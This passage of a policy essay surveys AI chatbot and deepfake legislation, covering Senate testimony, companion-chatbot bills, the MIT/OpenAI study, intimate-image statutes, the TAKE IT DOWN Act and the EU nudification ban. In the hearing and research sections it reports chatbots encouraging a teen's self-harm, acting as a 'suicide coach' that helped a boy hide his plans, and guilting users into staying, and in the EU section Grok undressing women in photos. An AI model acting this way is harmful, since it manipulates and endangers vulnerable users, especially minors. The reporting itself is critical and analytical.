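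Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turns a minimum standard into a maximum, because states could not respond to harms that Congress had not foreseen. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but argues that it overrides state law so broadly that it is harmful on balance as written. Bullock objects to giving up state authority in exchange for the draft's duties, not to the duties themselves, which are stronger than California's.

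The duty of care has reappeared in the Senate. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarised a Reuters report on negotiations between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws, ending the states' own experiments. By mid-September the negotiators had not published a text, and they still disagreed about who would run the safety tests. If the reported terms survive, Congress would adopt a duty of care like the one in SB 1047 and give the government the power to block releases, which the California bill left to the courts.

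Some opponents of heavy regulation also want a federal law. When Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a framework in October, Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the framework would help consumers and industry only if it replaced the states' separate rules. After the November elections, Londono (2026) reported in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the new Congress wanted heavier regulation, but that any bill would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation.

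## Companion chatbots: testimony at hearings and an advocacy model bill

Legislators who took up companion chatbots began with deaths that had already happened and heard about them from the parents, whereas bills on frontier models concern disasters that have not happened. A companion chatbot, such as Replika or Character.AI, is a program made to talk like a friend, lover or therapist, though people also confide in general assistants such as ChatGPT. In *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, Gluck and Fryc (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states as of mid-March 2026. Ten of the pending bills had passed at least one chamber, and all ten required notices at regular intervals, such as a reminder that the chatbot is not human.

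### Confiding in a program

In 1966, MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that could play a psychotherapist by turning typed remarks into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. Some psychiatrists thought such programs might treat patients. Weizenbaum replied in a 1976 book that people should not give computers tasks that call for human respect and understanding, even if computers perform them well.

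Weizenbaum's secretary knew ELIZA was a program and confided in it anyway, so reminding her of that would not have addressed his worry.

Later scholars looked at the companies behind the programs. People attribute human traits to things that talk, usually without thinking about it, and a company can encourage this by giving its chatbot a name and a memory and having it say it has feelings. The company profits if attached users stay longer. In 2025 Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that popular companion apps answered roughly four in ten farewells with an emotional appeal, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. In the team's experiments, messages like these kept adults talking for much longer.

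Linnea Laestadius, Celeste Campos-Castillo and colleagues had earlier analysed forum posts by Replika users. Some users felt they had to look after the chatbot's needs and emotions, and the attachment distressed them. Advocates then used the academic work in their campaigns. Claypool (2023), in *Chatbots Are Not People*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, wrote of the "designed-in dangers" of human-like systems.

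This literature contains two arguments that call for different remedies. One is that people are deceived about what they are talking to, which a notice can correct. The other is that people grow attached even when they know they are talking to a chatbot, in which case somebody has to change the design or keep vulnerable people away from the chatbot.

### A four-week experiment

The largest controlled study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), came from MIT and OpenAI, and four of its 11 authors were from OpenAI. It randomly assigned 981 adults to nine groups and asked them to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The groups combined three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice and an emotionally expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics and any topic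 they chose). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

At equal daily use, people who used the expressive voice finished 0.11 points lower on a five-point scale of dependence than those who used text. People who discussed personal topics ended up a little lonelier than those who chose their own topics (0.03 points on a four-point scale) but less dependent. These effects are tiny. The comparison between voice and text is also less clean than random assignment suggests, because people talked longer to the expressive voice (6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text) and the analysis adjusted for time.

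Participants who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, saw other people less and depended on it more. But they chose how long to talk, so the study cannot show that longer use caused these outcomes. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but this is weak evidence that chatbots help, since every group used one and the season may have improved people's moods.

The sample limits what a legislator can take from the study. The average participant was 40 years old and used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. Seven in ten had never tried a companion chatbot. A 14-year-old who talks to one for hours every night is far outside this range. Among heavy users, however, impersonal topics were associated with more dependence than a free choice of topic, so a law that covers only products sold as companions may miss some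 of the risk.

### The hearing of September 2025

On 16 September 2025 a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held a hearing on chatbots and children. It lasted an hour and 42 minutes, according to the transcript, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025). Each of the five witnesses had five minutes to speak, and senators questioned them in seven-minute turns. Hawley had asked Mark Zuckerberg of Meta to come or send somebody, but no company appeared.

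Three witnesses were parents:

- A mother from Texas, testifying as Jane Doe, said that a Character.AI chatbot had encouraged her autistic son to injure himself and turned him against his family. He was living in a treatment centre. The company argued that he had accepted a contract at 15 that capped its liability at $100.
- Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer died by suicide at 14 after months of romantic and sexual conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. She said that it never told him it was not human, and that the company was withholding his last messages as trade secrets.
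- Matthew Raine's son Adam, who was 16, had started using ChatGPT for homework. Raine said that it became a "suicide coach" and discouraged the boy from leaving a sign of his plans where his family would find it.

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, described tests in which researchers posed as teenagers. When their messages plainly referred to suicide, Meta's chatbot gave appropriate help in only about one in five conversations. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association said that adolescents start to crave social approval before they can control the impulse to seek it, and that chatbots supply approval without limit.

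Senator Katie Britt asked every witness for the one change that would matter most. Doe wanted safety checks before release, and Garcia wanted age verification to keep under-18s out. Raine said parental controls were a bare minimum, because he would not want a chatbot to speak to a 20-year-old the way one spoke to his son. Torney answered "no AI companions for minors". Prinstein's list began with frequent reminders that AI is not human, and included a ban on chatbots calling themselves therapists and a rule on who is liable for harm.

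### What happened to the evidence

Expert witnesses submit long written statements, but senators and reporters mostly react to the five minutes they hear. Prinstein (2025), in *Written Testimony of Mitchell J. Prinstein*, warned that several of his sources were preprints and preliminary data. He reported that some research with adults found less loneliness in the short term, while other research found more over time. He also wrote that he had seen no epidemiological data on how many people use chatbots as therapists. None of this was in his opening speech. He had written that "emerging research suggests" that young people trust AI more than their parents and teachers, but he told the senators that science reveals it. The footnote for that claim cites two works whose titles concern social media and early childhood education.

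The numbers changed too. Common Sense Media's survey had found that nearly three in four teenagers had used an AI companion at some time, while Prinstein said in his statement that just over half used one at least a few times a month. Torney told the senators that three in four "are already using" them. Senator Dick Durbin, the senior Democrat, recalled this as three-fourths of children being "involved", and Torney then restored the original wording. Prinstein had also cited an unpublished estimate that companion apps make up over 40 per cent of the AI apps children use. Britt repeated this as if children used 40 per cent of all AI apps, and nobody corrected her.

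When Britt asked about long-term effects, Prinstein did say that "we need desperately more research". Two days later, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, announced letters to five companies. The letters cited the parents' testimony and "increasing evidence" of grave harm.

Critics think this is a bad way to make law. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for a Washington think tank that takes money from technology companies, Ambrose (2026) describes a legislative reflex to "protect the children" from every new technology and calls for safeguards aimed at documented harms. The complaint has a sound statistical basis. Suppose 2,000 American teenagers die by suicide in a year and three-quarters of all teenagers have tried a companion chatbot. Even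 if chatbots had no effect on suicide, about 1,500 of those who died would have used one. A committee could hear from the parents of all 1,500 without learning whether chatbots caused any of the deaths.

But the parents had the chat logs, so they could show what the chatbots said, not just that their children used them. A log of a chatbot helping a suicidal boy hide his plans is enough, without a survey, to show that the product is behaving wrongly. Researchers could not easily have found this out, because the logs belong to the companies. In written answers after the hearing, Torney (*Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney*, 2025) said that platforms' terms of service create legal uncertainty for outside testers, and Prinstein (*Questions for the Record for Dr. Mitch Prinstein*, 2025) wanted a way to link usage records, with consent, to health data. In the dispute over frontier models,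 Casper and colleagues also objected to companies' control of the evidence.

In testimony to a House subcommittee in November 2025, Wei (2025), a psychiatrist, cited company research in which 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships and 2.9 per cent of conversations with Anthropic's Claude met emotional or psychological needs. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. The figure does not show how many of them the chatbot helped or harmed.

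The transcripts therefore justify rules about how a chatbot must respond to somebody in danger. They do not by themselves justify banning companion chatbots for all minors, because a ban would also affect teenagers whom the chatbots comfort or amuse, and nobody at the hearing knew how many teenagers are harmed and how many benefit.

### From the witness table to the bills

Nearly every remedy the witnesses proposed appeared in legislation, but several had been included before they testified. Durbin described the AI LEAD Act, his bill to let people sue AI companies, before the first witness spoke. Earlier in 2025, New York had enacted a requirement for reminders every three hours, and California's legislature had passed Senate Bill 243 a few days before the hearing. The parents gave senators of both parties a reason to act on ideas already in circulation, which is largely consistent with Kingdon's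 account of policy windows.

The closest match is the GUARD Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced six weeks later. It combined Torney's proposed ban on companions for minors with Prinstein's proposals for reminders and a ban on false professional credentials.

| | California SB 243 | California AB 1064 | GUARD Act, as introduced | People-First Chatbot Bill, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
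| Chatbots covered | Companions | Companions | Companions for the ban; all chatbots for the notices | Anything that simulates conversation |
| Reminders | To known minors, every three hours | None | To everyone, at the start and every 30 minutes | To everyone, at the start, every hour and when asked |
| Rules on design | A protocol on suicide; no sexually explicit images for minors | No companion for a child if it could foreseeably encourage serious harm | No companions for minors | For minors, disable features that pose an unreasonable risk |
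| Who can go to court | Injured users | Attorney general; injured children | Governments | Governments; users |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Vetoed October 2025 | Approved by a Senate committee in May 2026 | Before Congress and New Jersey's Assembly |

State Senator Steve Padilla had introduced SB 243 in January 2025, and Garcia campaigned for it. The version the state Senate passed 28 to 4 would also have prohibited chatbots from manipulating users' engagement, according to Tech Oversight's *Conservative Opposition to AI Moratorium Emerges, CA Advances Chatbot Bill*. This provision was the closest to the research on manipulative design. The Assembly removed it by amendment, for reasons not stated in the enacted text, and Common Sense Media withdrew its support for the bill.

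Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote California's bills on automated decisions, wrote AB 1064. It would have kept children from using any companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of, for example, encouraging self-harm. Governor Newsom feared that AB 1064 would amount to a total ban for minors, and he vetoed it on the day he signed SB 243, a weaker bill. His reading was fair. Almost any general chatbot can say something harmful with enough prompting, so a careful company would have shut children out. Newsom explained his veto publicly, but nothing in SB 243 explains why its ban on manipulating engagement was removed.

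Other legislatures have since moved from notices towards bans. In June 2026 New York's legislature unanimously passed S 9051, which would prohibit companion chatbots for under-18s and allow fines of $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). In Congress, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act in May, according to *Protecting Kids from GenAI* (2026), a digest by the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner. The House passed its own children's online safety package on 29 June. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators called the package "toothless", and that a Senate committee then advanced four rival bills, including measures on chatbots. The two chambers still have to agree on a text.

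### Do reminders work?

Reminders have some merit because they cost little, do not interfere with what adults choose to do, and address confusion that some users have. Prinstein described chatbots that claim their parents are calling them to dinner, and small children may well believe a talking toy is alive.

But the teenagers in the best-known cases seem to have been attached to their chatbots more than deceived into thinking they were human. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that Sewell Setzer knew his chatbot was not a real person, and that the app displayed a disclaimer above every chat saying that its characters' words were made up. Adam Raine was using ChatGPT, which is widely known to be AI. According to Senator Amy Klobuchar's summary of his father's written statement, ChatGPT referred Adam to a suicide hotline several times and then carried on the conversation.

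In February 2026 Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, who had studied the Replika users, published an opinion article on mandatory reminders in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument that people who knowingly seek out a chatbot are unlikely to gain much from being told what it is, and that isolated people may feel worse. The two researchers accept that a well-worded reminder at the right moment might help. Michigan State University (2026), Campos-Castillo's employer, says that they want researchers to test how reminders affect emotional dependence and which phrasing is best. The warning that reminders do harm is therefore still a hypothesis, but legislators in several states had adopted reminders before anybody had properly tested them.

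The interval SB 243 sets for the reminder, three hours of continuing conversation, is also odd. Garcia cited public reports that Character.AI's users spend a little over two hours a day on it, so the average user would never see the reminder, even if he talked for the whole time in one sitting. No one in the MIT and OpenAI study came close to three hours.

Judged by the three questions that distinguish a distortion from a compromise, the reminder laws preserve the argument about deception but lose the one about attachment. Weizenbaum and the Replika researchers claimed that people form bonds with machines even when they know that they are talking to a machine. A law that responds by reminding users of this drops that premise, although its sponsors justify it with the deaths of teenagers whose stories fit the argument about attachment far better than the one about deception. Companies have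 little reason to object to the reminders. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* includes disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient among the measures it recommends for federal law.

### The People-First Chatbot Bill

A coalition of advocacy groups thought this approach was too weak. In December 2025 the Consumer Federation of America, EPIC and Fairplay, a children's group, released a model bill that they had already shared with lawmakers in several states. In January 2026, EPIC's *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (2026) claimed more than 70 endorsements and called the proposals then in circulation "weak and unproductive". EPIC (2026) also told Maryland senators that H.B. 952, a bill with hourly notices, was "ineffective at solving these harms" as drafted.

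The model bill has notices too, but they are a minor part of it. The June 2026 version, *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), starts from the premise that chatbots are "products, not people", and compares them to chargers that catch fire and airbags that fail. Senator Blumenthal had made a similar comparison to toasters and car brakes at the hearing. The comparison matters legally because a company that sells a defective product can be liable without having been careless. Under the bill, a provider must pay for any injury its chatbot causes a user, even if the provider "exercised all reasonable care". SB 1047, the vetoed California bill on frontier models, only required developers to be careful.

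Suppose a 17-year-old stops sleeping and leaves school after months of nightly conversation with a chatbot that begs her not to log off. If her state had enacted SB 243, she would have received reminders, and the company might have complied fully with the law. Under the People-First bill, the begging could count as a design feature with an unreasonable risk of "compulsive usage", which the provider would have had to switch off for her. The attorney general could enforce that duty, and the teenager could sue for her injury without proving negligence, though she would still have to prove that the chatbot caused it. A jury would then decide the scientific question that the hearing left open, using her chat logs and testimony from expert witnesses on both sides.

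The drafters took more from the research than the senators did. They define emotional dependence partly as distress at the prospect of losing access to the chatbot, and Fang and colleagues' questionnaire measured something very similar. Providers would have to assess that risk and publish information about it every quarter, using metrics set by the attorney general. The bill covers users of any age, as Raine had asked, and every conversational system, so a homework assistant would be covered even if its provider didn't call it a companion. It also bars companies from using chat logs to target advertisements, which would weaken their commercial motive to encourage attachment.

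The model bill has weak points. Its duty to disable risky features applies only to minors, so a 20-year-old would get the hourly notice and the right to sue, but not that protection. Strict liability for "any injury" may push small providers out of the market, or lead companies to stop their chatbots from discussing distress with people who have nobody else to talk to. And because the drafters borrowed wording from existing laws wherever they could, text-matching software would struggle to distinguish bills based on the model from the laws it drew on.

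Here, though, the sponsors and drafters are open about the link. According to Fairplay's *People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House* (2026), legislators in seven states introduced versions during 2026, and Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar, both Democrats, introduced a federal one, H.R. 9619, on 9 July. On 19 October a New Jersey Assembly committee advanced A5607, which EPIC describes as based on the model. Kara Williams, one of the model's three authors, testified for the bill, so she acted as both a knowledge broker and an expert on the merits of a text she had helped draft. She spoke about liability and limits on personal data. A5607 still needs votes in both chambers and the governor's signature.

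The advocates' model bill has competition from narrower bills. In March 2026 Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* identified six state bills that closely resembled an Oregon law with reminders and suicide protocols, but narrowed it in similar ways. Five exempted chatbots housed inside another service. All six restricted lawsuits, in some cases allowing only the attorney general to sue, and applied the extra rules for children only when the company knew or was nearly certain of the user's age. Google supported three of the bills. A lobbyist for the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that counts Google and OpenAI as members, said he had seen no model bill. His group and the safety advocates objected to the age provisions for opposite reasons. The group argued that Hawaii's version could force companies to verify ages or collect too much data about their users. In September, McQue (2026)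 reported for NPR in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were still trying to exempt some of their main products. The exemption for built-in chatbots could cover Meta AI, which teenagers use inside Instagram and WhatsApp. Torney had named Meta AI at the hearing as one of the two worst chatbots his organisation tested.

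## Intimate deepfakes and the model statute written by a law professor

Mary Anne Franks, then a law professor at the University of Miami, published a model statute in 2013 that would make it a crime to disclose sexual pictures of people without their consent. A year later she and Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland, published the full argument for such a law. Advocates who had read the research wrote the People-First Chatbot Bill, and a company and advocacy groups wrote the rival templates behind bills on algorithmic discrimination. Franks, a scholar, wrote the model statute herself, so it is fairly easy to see what legislators changed.

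### Consent to one viewer

Citron and Franks (2014) begin *Criminalizing Revenge Porn* with a woman they call Jane, who let her boyfriend photograph her naked because he promised that nobody else would see the pictures. After they separated, he posted one on a website with her contact details, and strangers began to call and write, many of them asking for sex. The police told her that he had broken no law, because a single post was not a course of harassment and he had not threatened her. If he had taken the picture secretly, prosecutors might have charged him for publishing it.

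The main claim in Citron and Franks's article is that consent is limited to the context in which it is given. People who tell a financial adviser about their savings do not thereby allow the adviser to tell strangers, and a woman who gives her partner a picture does not agree to its publication. The wrong is the disclosure of a private image against its subject's wishes. Whether the discloser wants to hurt her, entertain others or make money "should be irrelevant", they write, because she loses her privacy in each case. Citron and Franks wanted a criminal law because few victims can afford to sue, many offenders have no money to pay damages, and a court judgment cannot take back a picture that has spread.

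They also answered the free speech objection. The US Supreme Court protects speech on matters of public concern more strongly than speech on purely private matters, and a private person's naked picture adds nothing to public debate. They wanted an exemption for cases of public interest, such as the explicit pictures that former congressman Anthony Weiner sent to a woman who released them while he was running for mayor of New York.

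Citron and Franks disagreed about what prosecutors should have to prove. Citron would have required proof that the offender knew the subject had not consented, while Franks would also have convicted someone who should have known. Citron thought a law might have to require proof of harm to the victim to survive in court, and Franks did not.

### Franks's text

In UVA Law's *History of CCRI*, a recorded conversation with Citron and a colleague, Franks explains how she came to draft the statute. In 2012 Holly Jacobs, whose intimate pictures were circulating online, had asked lawyers and the police for help without success. She then read law review articles, found one by Franks, who lived in the same city, and asked her to help change the law. Franks had never lobbied or drafted legislation, but she posted a model statute on a legal blog, where readers accused her of hating free speech. She revised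 parts of it in response but kept the central idea. Jacobs, Franks and Citron worked together in a new organisation, the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative.

*Drafting an Effective "Revenge Porn" Law* (Franks, 2021), a guide for legislators, contains a later version of the model statute. A person commits the offence by knowingly disclosing, or threatening to disclose, an image of an identifiable person whose intimate parts are exposed or who is engaged in a sexual act. The offender must know that the person has not consented, or be reckless about whether they have. Recklessness means knowingly taking a substantial and unjustified risk, and it falls between the two standards that Citron and Franks preferred in 2014. The offence applies whatever the offender's motive, but the statute exempts pictures of voluntary exposure in public or commercial settings and disclosures in the public interest, such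 as reporting a crime.

Franks included an optional requirement, in brackets, that the offender knew or should have known that the subject had a "reasonable expectation of privacy". She thought the phrase might emphasise that the law protects only private images, but feared that courts would find it ambiguous.

Before the Initiative existed, only New Jersey, Alaska and Texas had criminal laws that clearly covered the conduct. Franks (2017), in *"Revenge Porn" Reform*, says her text became the template for a federal bill in 2016 and for many state laws. By October 2021, 48 states had a law. South Carolina was the last to pass one, in May 2025, according to C.A. Goldberg, a law firm that represents victims. The Initiative advised drafters in most states, but Franks warned in her guide that the final laws did not always follow its advice.

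### "With the intent to harm"

In *But, I Didn't Mean to Hurt You*, Foley (2021) counted 50 such laws, covering 48 states, Washington, D.C., and Guam. Of these, 36 required intent to harm the victim in some way. Arizona's law, for example, applies only to disclosure "with the intent to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten or coerce the depicted person".

Suppose a man copies a dozen naked pictures from his flatmate's phone and sells them for $200 to a website that publishes them with her name. He hopes she will never find out. In Illinois, which based its law on the model statute, a prosecutor must show that she is identifiable, that a reasonable person would have understood the pictures to be private, and that he knew or should have known she had not agreed to their release. In Arizona the prosecutor must also prove that he meant to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten or coerce her, so his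 efforts to keep the sale secret from her will help his defence, even though an employer who searches for her name will find the pictures in either state.

Someone who shares pictures for amusement can use the same defence. Foley describes Marines United, a Facebook group with about 30,000 members where people posted explicit pictures of women in the US military. The group's code of conduct forbade threats, harm and harassment, so a member could have cited it as evidence that he intended none of these.

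In 2017 the Initiative surveyed 3,044 American adults who use social media. About one in 20, or roughly 150 people, admitted to sharing such a picture, and nearly 80 per cent of them said they had not wanted to hurt the person in it. That is a small group, and its members had good reason to make their motives sound innocent. But even if half of the 80 per cent were lying, an intent clause would exclude some 40 per cent of those who admitted sharing one.

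The arguments for the intent clause come mainly from defenders of free speech. According to MuckRock's *Revenge porn laws face an unexpected civil rights obstacle*, ACLU chapters in Maryland, Rhode Island and Arizona opposed laws without one. Rhode Island's legislature passed such a bill by large majorities, and Governor Gina Raimondo vetoed it in 2016. The American Booksellers Association's *Rhode Island Governor Vetoes "Revenge Porn" Bill as Threat to Free Speech* reports that the ACLU, press groups and booksellers had told her the bill would criminalise newsworthy, artistic, educational or historic pictures and leave booksellers unsure whether their books were legal. The bill exempted material of public concern, but a bookseller cannot know beforehand how a jury will read an exemption. An intent clause protects booksellers more reliably, since they plainly don't sell a book of photographs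 to harass the people in it.

There is also an argument from fairness. An 18-year-old who thoughtlessly forwards a picture to a friend has done something wrong, but a legislature may not want to treat him like a man who sets out to ruin his former wife.

The ACLU withdrew its opposition to California's 2013 bill because it was narrow enough, but that narrowness left some victims unprotected. The bill covered only pictures that the offender had taken himself, so it did not apply to a man who published a self-portrait that his girlfriend had sent him. The prosecutor also had to prove that the offender intended to cause serious emotional distress and that the victim suffered it.

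In her guide, Franks replies that the intent clause confuses an offender's state of mind with his motive. Criminal liability normally depends on whether somebody knew what he was doing, and seldom on why he did it. She would protect the press through the exemptions. She adds that the clause may be a constitutional weakness, since courts in North Carolina and New York had struck down cyberbullying laws partly because words such as "torment" were too vague. Every state already prohibits harassment, so a law limited to harassers adds little. For legislators who feel obliged to mention harm, she suggests a test of whether a reasonable person would know that the disclosure would cause it. Under that wording, the man who sold his flatmate's pictures would be guilty.

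### Three state supreme courts

The Vermont case began when a woman used a man's Facebook account to post naked pictures that another woman had sent him. In 2018 the state's Supreme Court upheld Vermont's law under strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show a compelling reason for restricting speech and no less restrictive way of achieving its aim. The court counted the law's intent clause among the features that kept it narrow, so the ruling helped the clause's supporters as well as its critics. A year later the court dismissed the charge because prosecutors could not show that the woman who sent the pictures had reasonably expected the man to keep them private, a requirement that Franks had left in brackets.

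Illinois passed a law without the clause, and the state's Supreme Court upheld it by five votes to two in *People v. Austin* in 2019. The defendant, Bethany Austin, had found naked pictures that a neighbour had sent to her fiancé. When the engagement ended and he blamed her for it, she sent his family a letter with copies of the pictures to explain what had happened. The court treated the law as a privacy rule that did not single out any viewpoint or subject, applied a less demanding test, and held that the legislature need not require a malicious motive. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2020, which left the ruling in place but did not endorse it.

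Austin's case is hard for Citron and Franks because many people would sympathise with her reasons, and a conviction could have meant prison. But the neighbour had lost her privacy whatever Austin's reasons were, and a judge can consider a forgivable motive at sentencing.

In Minnesota a man used his former girlfriend's passwords to obtain a video of her with somebody else, and then distributed it. The state's Court of Appeals struck down the law in 2019, partly because it had no intent clause. The Initiative defended the law in its brief to the state's Supreme Court in *Minnesota v. Casillas*, arguing that it restricted speech only on purely private matters. The court upheld the law in December 2020, even under strict scrutiny. Minnesota grades the offence by motive. The basic crime doesn't require an intent to harm, but an intent to harass or make a profit makes it a felony. The man who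 sold his flatmate's pictures would be guilty of the felony there. This answers the fairness argument better than an intent clause does, because the thoughtless 18-year-old commits the lesser crime and the law protects victims from both kinds of offender.

Some scholars think strict scrutiny gives too little weight to victims' own freedom of expression. *When Free Speech and Privacy Collide* points out that people may stop sharing intimate pictures with a partner if others can publish them without consequence.

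Raimondo openly chose free speech over privacy when she vetoed the bill. But a legislator who added the clause because lawyers told her the Constitution required it never weighed the privacy argument. That advice was at least plausible in 2014. The Illinois and Minnesota rulings made it much weaker, though courts elsewhere can still disagree.

### AI-made images

A deepfake is an image or recording that software has made or altered so that a real person seems to do or say something she did not. It does not fit the 2014 argument neatly, because no confidence has been broken if no private picture ever existed. It also does not fit the model statute, which covers a person "whose intimate parts are exposed", because the face in a faked picture is hers but the body may be someone else's or generated by software.

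The claim about consent still applies, however. Citron and Franks had concluded that nobody should be able to "turn others into objects of pornography without their consent", and a deepfake does that. Deepfakes can now be made from a profile photograph, and Franks observed in the UVA conversation that they had defeated the standard advice to women never to take intimate pictures.

Virginia extended its law to falsely created images in 2019 but kept the requirement that the offender intend to coerce, harass or intimidate, so the dispute over motive carried over to the new technology. According to the Joyful Heart Foundation, which supports survivors of sexual violence, most states now prohibit distributing both real and AI-made images, but significant gaps remain.

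The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act became law on 19 May 2025. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, traces its quick passage. Senator Cory Booker held up the bill in 2024 over its vague language and broad penalties, then accepted modest changes after pressure from victims' families and others. The revised bill passed the Senate by unanimous consent in February 2025, and the House approved it in April.

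The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable adult online without consent. It covers real pictures and "digital forgeries" in separate clauses. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law*, by NNEDV, a network of domestic violence organisations, attributes the term "digital forgery" to the Initiative. A forgery must look authentic to a reasonable person, so a crude cartoon falls outside the Act. The offence does not cover images of what the person voluntarily exposed in public or commercially, or images that are a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor.

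Congress combined the two sides' positions on motive. For adult victims, the publication must either be intended to cause psychological, financial or reputational harm or actually cause it. The flatmate would be guilty if his victim suffered any of these harms, whatever he intended. This is close to Citron's view in 2014 that a law might need proof of harm, and closer to the original argument than the 36 laws Foley counted. But the Initiative objected to an exception for people who publish intimate images of themselves, which, read literally, might protect a man who posts a video of himself with a woman who never agreed to its release.

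### Removal within 48 hours

The Act also requires platforms, meaning websites and apps that mainly host what their users post, to remove an image within 48 hours of a request from the victim or somebody acting for her, and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The request must be signed, identify the image, and state in good faith that she did not consent to its publication.

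Victims had good reason to want this. According to Franks's guide, Jacobs spent a month writing her dissertation by day and sending removal requests by night. The pictures disappeared, but within two weeks they were on 300 websites.

Citron and Franks had not proposed a removal duty. In 2014 they wrote that the federal crime they proposed would not change Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from most liability for users' posts, and would not target most platforms. The bill that contained the crime they had wanted also included a removal duty. The Associated Press reported in April 2025 that the Initiative had "serious reservations" and called the removal provision unconstitutionally vague and overbroad. The Initiative warned that platforms might have to delete a journalist's pictures of a topless protest.

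The provision is open to this objection because it lacks the limits in the criminal part of the Act. A critic quoted in Reason's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions* says that the exceptions for consensual commercial pornography and matters of public concern do not apply to removal requests. The EFF, a digital rights group, and eleven other organisations made a similar objection in a letter to the Senate. Gizmodo's *Activists Warn Newly Passed Bill to Combat Deepfakes Will Cause Online Chaos* adds that the Act has no safeguard against false complaints and reports the Initiative's view that the provision would probably be "counter-productive for victims".

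Suppose a small forum receives a request to remove a lawful picture. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the forum may face a large fine if it keeps the picture and has misjudged the case, but the Act protects it from liability if it removes the picture in good faith. Checking the facts takes time and brings the forum no benefit, so it will probably delete whatever anyone complains about. American copyright law has a similar removal system, but lets the person who posted the material object and have it restored. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires no such procedure. False requests could also delay the real ones at a company with few staff.

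Platforms had a year to prepare, and since 19 May 2026 the FTC has been able to enforce the removal duty and seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation. The Act gives victims no right to sue a platform that ignores them, so they depend on the agency's choice of cases. Some critics fear that political pressure will influence that choice. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill for himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online. Enforcement is also likely to reveal only failures to remove pictures, not excessive removals. Victims have a reason to complain to the FTC when a platform ignores their requests, but the agency cannot punish a platform for deleting too much, and the Act does not make platforms publish how many pictures they remove.

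Unlike the intent clause, the removal duty added a remedy to the one the scholars proposed rather than weakening it. Victims' advocates' support for the criminal provision helped to carry the whole bill. Congress heard the objections and was entitled to overrule them, but it gave no public reason for including the exceptions in one part of the Act and not the other.

### The European ban on the tool

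The American laws apply once somebody publishes a picture or threatens to. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has intervened earlier, by banning AI systems that make such pictures. The Digital Omnibus, the package that delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties, added to the Act's list of prohibited practices "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. The ban also covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The Commission's original proposal, in November 2025, did not include the ban. Parliament and the national governments added it after users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs around the new year.

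The ban applies mainly to the companies that supply such systems. It covers apps built for the purpose and general image generators whose suppliers have not taken reasonable measures to prevent this use. The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

| Conduct | Franks's model statute | State law with an intent clause | TAKE IT DOWN Act | EU nudification ban |
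|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a flatmate's real pictures online | Covered | Only with intent to harm | Covered if he intended or caused harm | Not covered |
| Posting a realistic AI-made picture of a colleague as a joke | Doubtful | Only if the state covers AI images, and with intent to harm | Covered if he intended or caused harm | The app's supplier is liable |
| Making such a picture and showing it to nobody | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | The app's supplier is liable |
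| Refusing a victim's removal request | Not covered | Not covered | The platform is liable | Not covered |

The ban on undressing apps depends on whether the subject consented, and it applies even to suppliers who only wanted to make money. This makes it closer to Citron and Franks than most American state laws are. It also avoids much of the dispute over free speech, since a regulator can stop the sale of an app without deciding which published pictures are newsworthy.

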